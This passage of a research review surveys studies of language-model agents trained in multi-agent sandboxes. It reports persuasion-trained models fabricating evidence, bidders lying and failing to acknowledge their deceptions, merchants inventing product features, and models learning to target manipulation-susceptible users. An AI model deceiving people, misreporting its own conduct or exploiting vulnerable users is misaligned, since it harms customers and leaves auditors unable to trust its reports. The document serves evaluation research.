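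El and Zou call their result emergent misalignment, a term that usually means broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow kind. They tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained for, so their results don't show whether rule-breaking would spread after release.

### Stronger pressure and a harder audience

Fabricated claims are easier to count when the agent has a fixed file of evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and was supposed to argue only from the evidence listed for the case. A larger model acted as juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in that probability.

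After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the prosecutor could move a stubborn juror from a 10% chance of conviction to about 96%. Over the same period, its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutor lied more when jurors were harder to persuade. By the end of training, nearly every game against a stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% against a neutral one. A developer who makes the simulated customers more resistant without making them better at checking facts could therefore make the problem worse.

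The habit also appeared in two settings where the models had no training, one about persuading a buyer to view a house and one about nutrition advice. In these, the larger of the two main models more than doubled its fabricated claims. This is better evidence of a general tendency than El and Zou's tests, although all three settings reward persuasion and use a language model as the listener.

Wei and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with higher conviction probabilities across 8,800 games. Misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change its belief and inventing facts were among the strongest. Logical argument also worked well. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first.

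Some of the invented claims were probably mistakes. When the researchers asked models whether their own fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. Training made the inventions more blatant and the model less able to recognise them. An auditor who relies on the agent to admit its lies would miss more of them as training continued.

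Reward for persuasion doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that the rate of lying rose by only 2 points after 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards a business goal, too little to distinguish from chance. The training was half as long and the task was different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But a buyer can't infer deception from the reward alone and needs measurements from the actual training run.

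### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for the Bidding Arena and tested six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each agent rewrote its own instructions once, after a single session.

The scenarios give agents a strong reason to lie. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can meet the price but needs 21 days, while the other can finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500. The client is instructed to consider whether a bidder did "explicitly promise to meet the constraints", and the session ends when the client picks a winner. Nobody delivers the shop, so a bidder gains as much from a false promise about the deadline as from a true one.

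When the bidders' instructions didn't mention deception, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Each model's rate rose by 4 to 8 points, or two to four scenarios out of 50. The share of conversational turns with a false claim rose more, by 12 to 20 points. Most of the lying would therefore already appear in a parent model, before the sandbox, and the rewriting made it more frequent.

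The models' success rates also rose, from 2–10% to 20–48%, but this change is hard to interpret. The earlier figures match those from a version where each bidder sends a single message. In that version, no model won more than 12% of its sessions in one seat or 8% in the other, even though the client was supposed to name a winner every time.

Ying and colleagues also let bidders question each other over several turns. This barely reduced lying, and the bidder in the main results still made false claims in 80% to 92% of sessions. A rival can point out contradictions, but it can't see the other bidder's private profile, so it is unlikely to expose an agent that lies consistently.

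### Does deception transfer better than honesty?

Ying and colleagues claim that deceptive strategies carry over to new situations and honest ones often don't. To test this, they gave three groups of agents different guidance before the rewrite. They told the first group only to aim to do better. They told the second not to lie, since being caught would ruin their reputation, and the third that ethics came second to victory. They call the first condition neutral, but those agents still learned from winning and losing, so it isn't a neutral control.

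The test used only three models and ten scenarios, and the bidders' instructions explicitly allowed deception. Each agent developed its strategy in one scenario and then applied it in the other nine. Gemini and Qwen won all nine contracts after guidance to deceive, whereas Qwen won 67%, or about three fewer contracts, after guidance to be honest. The unimproved agents won between 11% and 22%.

These figures measure whether winning transfers to new settings, not whether honesty does. If a bidder truthfully says it needs 21 days and loses the contract, the test records a failure even though the bidder stayed honest in a new setting. To compare how well the two dispositions survive, an evaluator would have to count false claims in the nine new scenarios and in the original one.

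It is also doubtful that the honesty-guided agents were honest. Gemini won every contract in the main comparison under that guidance, so an agent with the honest prompt could compete. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for unguided agents and 5.5 for Kimi under guidance to deceive. They made those claims in fewer turns, about 40% of the total. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as greater rhetorical effort, but they define it as the number of distinct deceptive claims. Their threat about reputation was also empty, because nothing in the arena could detect lies.

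GPT-4o served as both the client and the auditor. The roles were partly separate because only the auditor could see the private profiles, and in a check of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time. But every successful strategy in the study succeeded by persuading GPT-4o, which may miss the same subtle kinds of misdirection in both roles. Repeating the transfer test with a different client would show how much of the advantage depends on GPT-4o being the client.

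The agents' accounts of their own behaviour became less reliable after guidance to deceive. Unguided and honesty-guided agents acknowledged every deception the auditor found. Gemini and Qwen agents guided to deceive failed to acknowledge about 30% of their deceptions, often because they had relabelled them as bluffing or a necessary tactic.

### When the audience adapts too

Real customers learn, so training an audience alongside the persuaders might make lying unprofitable. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simplified New York City. In each generation, 150 travellers looked for their destinations while 100 persuaders, paid in advertising revenue, tried to send them past billboards. Travellers couldn't tell persuaders from other travellers. Both sides ran on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the researchers trained each side over ten generations on examples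 labelled as desirable or undesirable for its own goal.

The share of travellers who reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, but they got hardly any better at avoiding billboards. At the start, 76.0% passed at least one. That share fell to a low of 70.7% in the eighth generation but was back at 76.0% by the tenth. With 150 travellers, each of these billboard figures has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so even the drop in the eighth generation may not have been a real improvement.

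The headline rate also overstates the persuaders' influence. Billboards were passed by 49.5% of travellers who never met a persuader, 56.6% of those who had one contact and 94.8% of those who had several. Travellers who got lost had more time to meet persuaders and to pass billboards, so persuasion may not explain all of the difference.

Travellers in every generation rejected more than 90% of the persuaders' suggestions to visit a billboard, but they also rejected between 83% and 88% of useful suggestions from fellow travellers. Because they ignored most suggestions from anyone, their refusals don't show good judgement. Early refusals were also a poor guide to the outcome, since 84.6% of travellers who turned down a persuader at first ended up at a billboard later.

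The experiment can't show that competition taught the persuaders to deceive, because they were described as con artists and instructed not to hesitate to lie. A steady success rate could mean that neither side learned anything or that both improved at the same pace. Playing the final travellers against the original persuaders, and the final persuaders against the original travellers, would show which happened. A buyer offered an agent from such a sandbox should ask for these matches.

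### Broken announcements without permission to lie

Some agents mislead others even when nobody has trained, rewarded or asked them to do so. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues had twenty GPT-5 mini agents play a game about managing shared resources. The agents built industry and armies and could attack their neighbours, but they all lost if they used up the common environment. In some versions, each agent announced whom, if anyone, it would attack on its next turn.

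When the instructions didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements didn't match what the agent did next, compared with 65% when the instructions permitted lying. Most mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up at most about 2% of announcements.

A mismatch between announcement and action is weak evidence of a lie, however. An agent may announce an attack in good faith, then change its mind because its target grew stronger or another neighbour attacked it first. The 21-point increase with permission is more informative, since agents in both conditions had similar reasons to change their plans. The agents never trained, so the 44% figure is the kind of baseline to collect from a parent model.

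Bhandary and colleagues also showed some agents a record of how often each neighbour had kept its word. The overall rate of mismatches barely changed, but broken promises of peace, already rare, became rarer. A neighbour who hears an empty threat loses little and has little reason to retaliate, which may be why the record discouraged only the most damaging kind of falsehood.

### What checks, reputations and repeat customers would change

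Verification directly raises the detection rate. If the client in the Bidding Arena paid only on delivery, the junior developer's promise of a website in 14 days would fail every time, and lying about deadlines would become unprofitable once the penalty exceeded the gain. Bidders would probably shift to claims that nobody can test, such as "high-quality materials". Verification would also help less with services like car repair, where a customer may never learn whether the work was necessary.

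Reputation extends the penalty for lying to future sales, but only if somebody notices the lie. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied online merchants whose platform sees customer complaints but never the truth about the products. Under competitive pressure, merchants invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite instructions to be honest. Penalising every complaint would punish honest sellers for mistaken complaints, so the platform ignores complaints up to roughly the rate an honest seller would receive.

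Customers also scrutinise well-rated sellers less, which makes their lies harder to deter. Yang and colleagues assume that a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect rating. By the condition above, the penalty for the top-rated seller must then be 4.6 times as large to deter the same lie, and their rule increases it accordingly. A platform that sees only complaints can't measure this ratio.

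The merchants lied less when lying reduced their sales, but this depended on a short note, added after their rating fell, with an instruction to reconsider their behaviour. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correction. Merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they did kept inventing features, so the honesty was strategic and depended on the ratings.

Customers also have to act on the ratings they see. In the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the simulated buyers didn't use this difference systematically. Even so, deceptive sellers took only 10% to 17% of revenue in the worst case, when they made up nine of the twelve sellers. With six deceptive sellers, setting the buyers up to be more sceptical cut those sellers' share of revenue by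 about 30%.

Repeat customers make a discovered lie more expensive. Suppose, as before, that an honest pitch wins half the time and a false one 60%. After each purchase, a satisfied customer returns with probability p, while a buyer who discovers the lie never does. If d is now the chance that a buyer discovers it, and lost custom is the only penalty, the lie brings in an extra 0.1/(1 − p) sales and is expected to lose 0.6 × d × p/(1 − p). Lying therefore pays when

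d × p < 1/6.

If 70% of customers return, lying is profitable only when fewer than about 24% of buyers find out. But if fewer than one in six return, lying is profitable even when every buyer finds out. A negotiating agent that meets most of its customers only once is in the second situation, and only reviews, refunds or the law would make lying less profitable.

Repeated dealings may not make agents more honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which a seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Without legal liability, sellers with default instructions tried to defraud customers when they could, and kept doing so over repeated dealings. Reputation often reduced overcharging slightly but increased the sale of unnecessary services, which are harder for a customer to recognise. Instructing sellers to care about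 fairness or about the total benefit to both sides almost eliminated fraud.

A developer who can't give the simulated audience better information can penalise deception in the training reward. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty from their prosecutor by combining guidance about acceptable tactics, a few clean examples, and a deduction for each forbidden tactic that an auditing model detected. Training the model to recognise fabrications did not reliably reduce them. Lies that the auditing model misses are still rewarded, so a different auditor with access to the true facts should do the final count of false claims.

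## Testing whether cooperation holds with new partners, stories and games

When Ying and colleagues tested their bidders in new scenarios, they measured how many contracts the bidders won rather than how many lies they told. A better test would measure the same behaviour in every setting and change one feature of the setting at a time, starting close to training. Developers need several such tests because good behaviour in training is usually consistent with more than one goal.

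### How training leaves the goal open

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks in mazes. In the basic version, each maze contained one object, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. It could get full reward by heading for crosses, for red things, or for any object, so the reward didn't favour any one of these goals.

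Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single object and 96 on one object and then another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which of the two an agent would pick more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which they attribute to the type of network. So the network's biases helped determine the agents' goals where the reward left them open.

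Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young fitted a model to their results in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the rewarded object's value to a target and divides the increase among its features according to how fast the network learns each one. The simplified example below uses a target of 10 and a network that learns shape four times as fast as colour.

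| Feature | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on blue crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Red | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.4 |

A blue cross is already worth 8 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 2 points to bring it to 10. A red cross is then worth 11.6. The agent does well on its new task, but the model predicts that if the agent sees both objects together, it will choose the red cross, its old goal, about 83% of the time.

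This counts against Ngo's hope that developers could begin with competition and remove the aggression later through safer training. The evidence is weak, because Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training run per agent, and the mazes contained no other agents. They also trained some agents with a decoy, an object in the maze that earned no reward. A decoy can rule out some unintended goals, because an agent that heads for any cross will waste steps on a blue one. In a simulated marketplace, the equivalent is a trader whom the agent can cheat without risk, provided that the reward still favours honesty.

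### The series of tests

Each test changes something that might have been holding the agent's cooperation in place.

| What changes | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partners | Cooperation doesn't depend on meeting copies or familiar habits | The agent learned its old partners' conventions, or the new ones gave it good reason to stop |
| The story, with the same payoffs | Cooperation doesn't depend on the wording used in training | The agent was responding to cues |
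| The game | The agent can find the cooperative move under different rules | It learned another goal, or doesn't understand the new game |
| The length of the visible history | Cooperation can survive a long record that includes setbacks | Old defections outweigh the tendency to cooperate |
| The kind of world | Cooperation isn't tied to the format of a game | The agent lost the disposition, or lacks the skills to act on it |

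The parent model also has to take every test, as a baseline. The tests are only roughly ordered, and an agent can pass a later one after failing an earlier one. All the partners in these tests are programs, and moving to human partners is a further step.

### New partners

Melting Pot, the suite of multi-agent games, established the usual way to run the first test. Leibo and colleagues divide each game into a substrate (the map, objects and physical rules) and a background population (the other agents). Together they make a scenario, which is used only for testing. Developers train a group of agents on the substrate, then place it in scenarios with background agents it has never met. Because each agent is part of the others' environment, the researchers could create new tests by training new background agents, and they built more than 80 scenarios this way. The scenarios revealed weaknesses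 that training performance had hidden.

Google DeepMind (2021) describes tests that mix trained agents with unfamiliar ones in different proportions. The proportion can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent cooperates with copies of itself 95% of the time and with strangers 40% of the time. If four in five of its partners are copies, it cooperates in 84% of encounters. If only one in five is a copy, the figure drops to 51%, though the agent is the same.

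The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied this protocol to language agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In text-based situations run by a game master, the agents haggled over fruit, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends or played social dilemmas on a reality show. Copies of the tested agent formed the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, with outsiders making up the rest. The visitor results are the most relevant to a company that buys one agent to deal with other firms' agents.

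Twenty-five teams entered. All their agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model now well out of date, and the teams supplied only the code around it, which handled things like memory and planning. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 they hadn't seen.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score in a scenario to 1 for the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting, or fitting the practice scenarios so closely that performance elsewhere suffers.

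The contest tests whether an agent can find a good deal among strangers, so a score doesn't prove that the agent was selfish or well-meaning. Some low-scoring agents lost track of their task, and the underlying model sometimes produced nothing relevant. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could reach its own goal only if others gained too, and a selfish agent that understood this would cooperate. To learn whether an agent would treat strangers fairly even when it could gain by cheating, an evaluator would need scenarios that give it that opportunity.

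### A new story with the same payoffs

Changing the story tests for habits tied to particular cues, though an agent that cooperates only as a strategy should pass as well.

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, ran such a test with the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five language-model agents. In each of ten rounds, teammates speak in turn and then vote, and the majority decides whether the team cooperates. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Scores are multiplied by three in round 5, five in round 8 and ten in round 10, so the last round accounts for 40% of the points. Two teams that always cooperate earn a combined 150 points.

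Hsing and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate speeches that a larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote for games set in five stories, about climate policy, a pandemic, AI safety research, an election and technical standards. They used a filter to keep speeches in which Kimi-K2 chose to cooperate whatever the other team had done and defended that choice by appealing to everyone's welfare. The filter removed arguments for retaliation. The researchers then tested the trained agent in three versions of the game it hadn't seen: a trade war, a dispute over computing hardware, and the bare game with no story.

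In these versions, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five trained agents reached 95.6%. Cooperation was about as high as in the training stories, so it didn't depend on their wording. These figures are averages, however, and results may vary widely between stories. In a separate set of five runs, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the hardware dispute, but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war.

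A control suggests that not all of the gain came from learning to cooperate. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Qwen on general reasoning problems, and when one of these agents joined four untrained ones, cooperation rose to 41%. Measured against this control, cooperative training added 21 points instead of 37. The contrast is clearer for whole teams, since five control agents cooperated in just 31% of rounds. The control is imperfect because it was trained on about 10,600 examples, while the cooperative training set had 300,000.

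To find out how one trained agent influenced four others, Hsing and colleagues let it recommend a vote but not argue for it. Cooperation fell from 62% to 38%, and they conclude that persuasion drives the effect. The votes that teammates changed after hearing the trained agent are consistent with this, with 61 moving towards cooperation, though 28 moved away from it.

But muting seems to have changed the trained agents too. With four of them on a team of five, cooperation fell from 98% to 50%. A team needs three votes to defect, and the untrained member has only one, so at least two trained agents must have voted to defect in about half the rounds. Perhaps they needed to write out the argument in order to choose cooperation. A buyer who shortens such an agent's answers to save money might also lose some of its cooperation.

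It is also unclear how the opposing teams played. According to a note in the appendix, the other team defected in every round of the main experiments. Cooperating would then have lost the agent's own team 3 points in an ordinary round and 30 in the last, so the 62.2% would measure willingness to be exploited. But the muted test doesn't fit this description. Some teams in that test cooperated half the time and had an average combined score of 0, which is possible against a constant defector only if a team cooperates in every round.

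The researchers also waited until teams were cooperating steadily and then replaced the trained agents with untrained ones. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one trained agent, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three. It barely fell in the pandemic and AI safety stories but dropped steeply in the election story and the bare game. The rates after the replacement are far above 24.8%, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the teams were already cooperating at high rates beforehand. The untrained agents could also see the results of earlier rounds, so they may just have continued a successful pattern.

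The removal test measures an agent's effect on the other agents in its group, which can be harmful as well as helpful. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent on arguments for defection and placed it among untrained Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. A company that adds an imported agent to a group of its own agents should therefore retest those agents after it joins.

### A new game

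In a new game, the agent has to work out which move is cooperative. The game tests the agent's values only if agents with different goals would choose different moves. A stag hunt can fail to meet this condition. Each player does best by cooperating if the other does too, so even a selfish agent will cooperate with a partner it trusts to do the same.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language-model agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards taken from moral philosophy. A utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. A deontological reward, based on a rule about actions, penalised the agent for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. In the ordinary game, both rewards favour cooperating with a cooperative partner. They favour different actions if the payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 8. Defecting on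 a cooperator then produces a total of 8 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation, so a utilitarian agent should exploit its partner, while an agent that follows the rule should not. A developer can use small changes like this to test which goal an agent has learned.

Tennant and colleagues tested their agents on four other simple games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. But when the researchers swapped the meanings of the labels for the two moves, the agents' behaviour changed. This suggests that the agents had partly learned to respond to the labels instead of to what the moves did. Swapping labels takes almost no effort and is worth doing before any more elaborate test of transfer.

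They also used moral rewards to retrain agents that had learned a selfish strategy from the game's own payoffs, and the agents abandoned that strategy. Given the maze results, good behavior in the game used for retraining isn't enough to show that the selfish goal is gone. Evaluators should look for it in games that resemble the original selfish training but weren't used in the retraining.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that these test games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, for the results to prove much about generalisation. Hsing and colleagues also tested trained agents in a slightly less similar game, a public goods game in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot, without voting. Average contributions by the untrained players rose from 58.5 with no trained agents to 73.4 with four. This again measures the trained agents' influence on others,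 which was much smaller than in the game they trained on.

The choice of games affects whether training on several of them makes cooperation more general. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) trained agents on a curriculum of progressively more complex games, which reduced their payoffs by 27.4% in a later public goods game with punishment. By contrast, letting agents send a one-word message raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%. An agent that cooperates in a sandbox with a chat channel may therefore need one to cooperate in deployment, and an evaluator should run the same game with and without the channel.

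In 2026, *Pedagogical Games* reported transfer to settings that differed more from training. Its agents trained with moral rewards on numerical games without moral language, and took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive settings with quite different content. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, which provided most of the evidence on training rules in the earlier section on reciprocity, didn't have this effect. One possible reason is that an agent can do well in a two-player game by tracking a single partner, while a public goods game requires it to consider a group.

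### A longer history

An agent may cooperate through a ten-round test but become hostile once it can see a long record of its dealings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They used seven open models and four games of up to 500 rounds, and ran each combination three times. They ran all the agents in a game on the same model, told them to aim for long-term reward, and said that another round was very likely to follow.

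As the visible history grew, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. The table gives average cooperation for two OpenAI models.

| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-120B, trust game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47% | 42% | 3% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 83% |
| 3 | 85% | 100% | 99% |
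| 10 | 23% | 100% | 58% |
| 80 | 21% | 100% | 7% |

The smaller model lost most of its cooperation when the visible history grew from three rounds to ten, so even a fairly short test could have caught the problem. The larger model's cooperation stayed steady in the prisoner's dilemma but collapsed in the trust game, so passing a history-length test in one game doesn't guarantee passing it in another. Removing the history altogether is a poor remedy, because both models cooperated far less with no past rounds visible than with one.

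Liu and colleagues think the problem starts with occasional defections, which remain visible for more rounds when agents see a longer history. If stray defections occur in 1% of rounds, a one-round window contains a defection 1% of the time, while an 80-round window contains at least one 55% of the time. An agent that retaliates whenever it sees a defection will do so much more often with the longer window, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

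Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented records of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. This suggests the drop came mostly from the history's content, not its length. They also told agents to answer without reasoning first, which often increased cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. Turning on a reasoning mode after an agent has been approved could therefore change its behavior as much as a new prompt would.

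Training can reduce the effect. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to favour cooperation itself.

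The fine-tuned agents also played against copies of themselves, so a cooperation rate near 100% could mean either that they forgive or that they can't retaliate. A test of long histories therefore needs at least one partner that defects once by accident and then returns to cooperation, to see whether the agent forgives, and another that keeps defecting, to see whether the agent ever protects itself.

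### A different kind of world

The test in the Hsing study that differed most from training moved the agents, without further training, from team debates to Sugarscape. In this simulation, 100 agents gather sugar and spice on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent uses up both resources and starves if either runs out. Half need mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they depend on trade. To trade, two agents chat and negotiate an exchange, then each decides whether to deliver what it promised. Afterwards, they can revise their beliefs and their rules for dealing with others.

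Hsing and colleagues compared a population of trained agents with an untrained population, and gave both the same instructions to put themselves first and exploit others.

| Result | Trained agents | Untrained agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that died of old age instead of starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |

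The result is striking because the cooperation survived a new world, a switch from group debate to private bargaining, and a prompt that told the agents to behave badly. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the weights in a way that a prompt couldn't easily override. The evidence that the agents' outlook changed is weaker. On a scale from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism, the trained agents started at −0.8 and moved up by an average of 0.046.

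Another important gap in the comparison is that every trained agent dealt only with copies of itself. When all the traders keep their promises, trade goes smoothly and everyone lives longer, but this doesn't show what happens when one of them meets a cheat. The filter had removed retaliation from the training examples, so the agent may well keep delivering goods to partners who never pay. It would then resemble the agents trained on summed reward, which did very well with each other but badly against greedy partners.

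Another experiment mixed trained agents, this time given altruistic instructions, with untrained agents given neutral instructions. Between 76% and 83% of encounters between the two kinds ended in a trade, compared with about 35% when all the agents were untrained. This is an encouraging sign that trained agents can cooperate with ordinary partners, though the altruistic instructions may account for part of the increase. The presence of trained agents had little effect on how untrained agents treated one another. The trading success rate among untrained agents stayed between 30% and 35% when trained agents made up 20% or 40% of the population, and reached only 38% when they made up half.

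The study did not place a single trained agent among untrained agents instructed to exploit others. Such a run would show how often the trained agent delivers without being paid and whether it keeps trading with agents that have cheated it. It would also help to repeat the whole series with an agent that learned to cooperate by competing. The agent in this study copied selected speeches and never competed against rivals, so its results provide little evidence about whether dispositions produced by selection pressure would carry over as well to new partners, stories and games.

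## Judging what carries over from simulated partners to real users

The tests in the previous section used only programs as partners. The next step would be to train agents in a multi-agent sandbox, measure how often they cooperate, lie or exploit there, and then measure how often they do the same with people who have something at stake. No published study seems to do all of this. The closest one used small networks in a simple game and mostly measured what people thought of the agents. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from language models that learned good or bad behaviour in other kinds of training and were then given unfamiliar requests.

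### Selfish and considerate agents meet people

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coloured coins in a small room. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Each coin therefore adds 1 to the combined score if the matching player takes it and subtracts 1 otherwise. Two players who take every coin they can end up with a combined score of about zero.

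The researchers trained selfish and prosocial agents in self-play. Selfish agents pursued only their own points, while prosocial agents were built to prefer outcomes in which both players did equally well. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid their partner's coins, and their combined score rose. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by overriding half of its moves.

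In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each of the four agents, for 10 cents a point. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and rated each agent consistently from round to round. They preferred both prosocial agents, even the clumsy one, to both selfish agents. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins. In a later study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their scores did.

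The difference between the considerate and selfish agents evidently survived the switch from copies to people, since strangers noticed it within minutes. But the strangers' warmth ratings didn't measure how many coins the agents stole, and the game was the same one the agents had trained on. These agents also couldn't distinguish people from programs, because a human player was just another coloured square. A language model often can from a partner's wording, so it could treat the two differently. The considerate motive was also built into the reward rather than emerging from training with other agents, and the agents trained only on their own score turned out selfish.

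Two studies also tested simulation-trained planners, agents that manage a group instead of playing in it, with real people. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner in simulation to recommend which members of a group should be connected. In 13 groups of people playing for money, cooperation averaged 77.7% at the end of the game, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups with fixed connections. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained networks to imitate human players in a game about a shared resource, then trained a planner on these imitations. The planner got real participants to keep contributing.

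So a skill learned on simulated people can work on real ones, at least when the simulation draws on human behaviour. But the planners weren't players in the dilemma and had nothing to gain by cheating anyone, so their success is weak evidence that a trading agent would stay honest. The human ratings of hidden-role players described earlier don't resolve this question either, because those raters only read transcripts.

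### How people differ from simulated partners

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained in self-play coordinated well with copies of themselves in a cooperative cooking game but did much worse with people, who didn't share their conventions. Strouse and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2021 without human data by training an agent with varied partners, including some from early in training that were still unskilled. In both studies the players shared a single score, so the agents' failures came from poor coordination rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

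People also vary more than simulated partners do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the same networks of players as an earlier human experiment. The models matched some of the group's overall patterns of cooperation, but they differed from one another less than people do. A sandbox in which one model plays every customer probably also has too little variation between customers.

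For an agent that is honest only as a strategy, this variation can matter more than the average. In the earlier example, a lie added 10 percentage points to the chance of a sale, getting caught lost the agent two sales, and a 10% detection rate was enough to make it honest. If one in five real customers detects half of the lies they are told and the others detect none, the average detection rate is still 10%. But an agent that can tell the two groups apart can lie only to the customers who never detect lies, gaining 0.10 sales from each lie, or an average of 0.08 per customer across both groups. The agent would have been honest throughout the sandbox, but that record would mislead the buyer about how it treats real customers.

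Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to target users who were susceptible to manipulation and treated the others acceptably, which keeps the average rate of bad behaviour low. An evaluator therefore needs separate results for the most susceptible users.

Users also change in response to the agent. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques blames several safety failures, including manipulation, on training that treats the user as a fixed part of the environment. The same simplification defines naive multi-agent reinforcement learning. A customer who notices that an agent's first offer is always inflated will start bargaining harder, and may also warn others or sue the company. A simulated customer does these things only if the developer thought to include them.

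### Three ways bad behaviour can carry over

An agent that has learned to exploit its partners in the sandbox might exploit everyone after release, or only people in situations that resemble the sandbox. Or later training might have suppressed the behaviour except when a particular cue triggers it.

| Outcome | Requests unlike the sandbox | Requests like the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreads | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |
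| Stays in context | Behaves well | Misbehaves, more often the closer the resemblance |
| Hidden by later training | Behaves well, including on most standard safety tests | Misbehaves when a cue from training appears |

A buyer who has only the finished agent may be unable to tell whether its misbehaviour was always confined to certain situations or was once widespread and then hidden by later training. A copy saved before that training would help, because if the copy misbehaves everywhere, the later training must have hidden something. The main studies of these outcomes didn't train models among other agents, so they apply to multi-agent sandboxes only by analogy.

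### When it spreads

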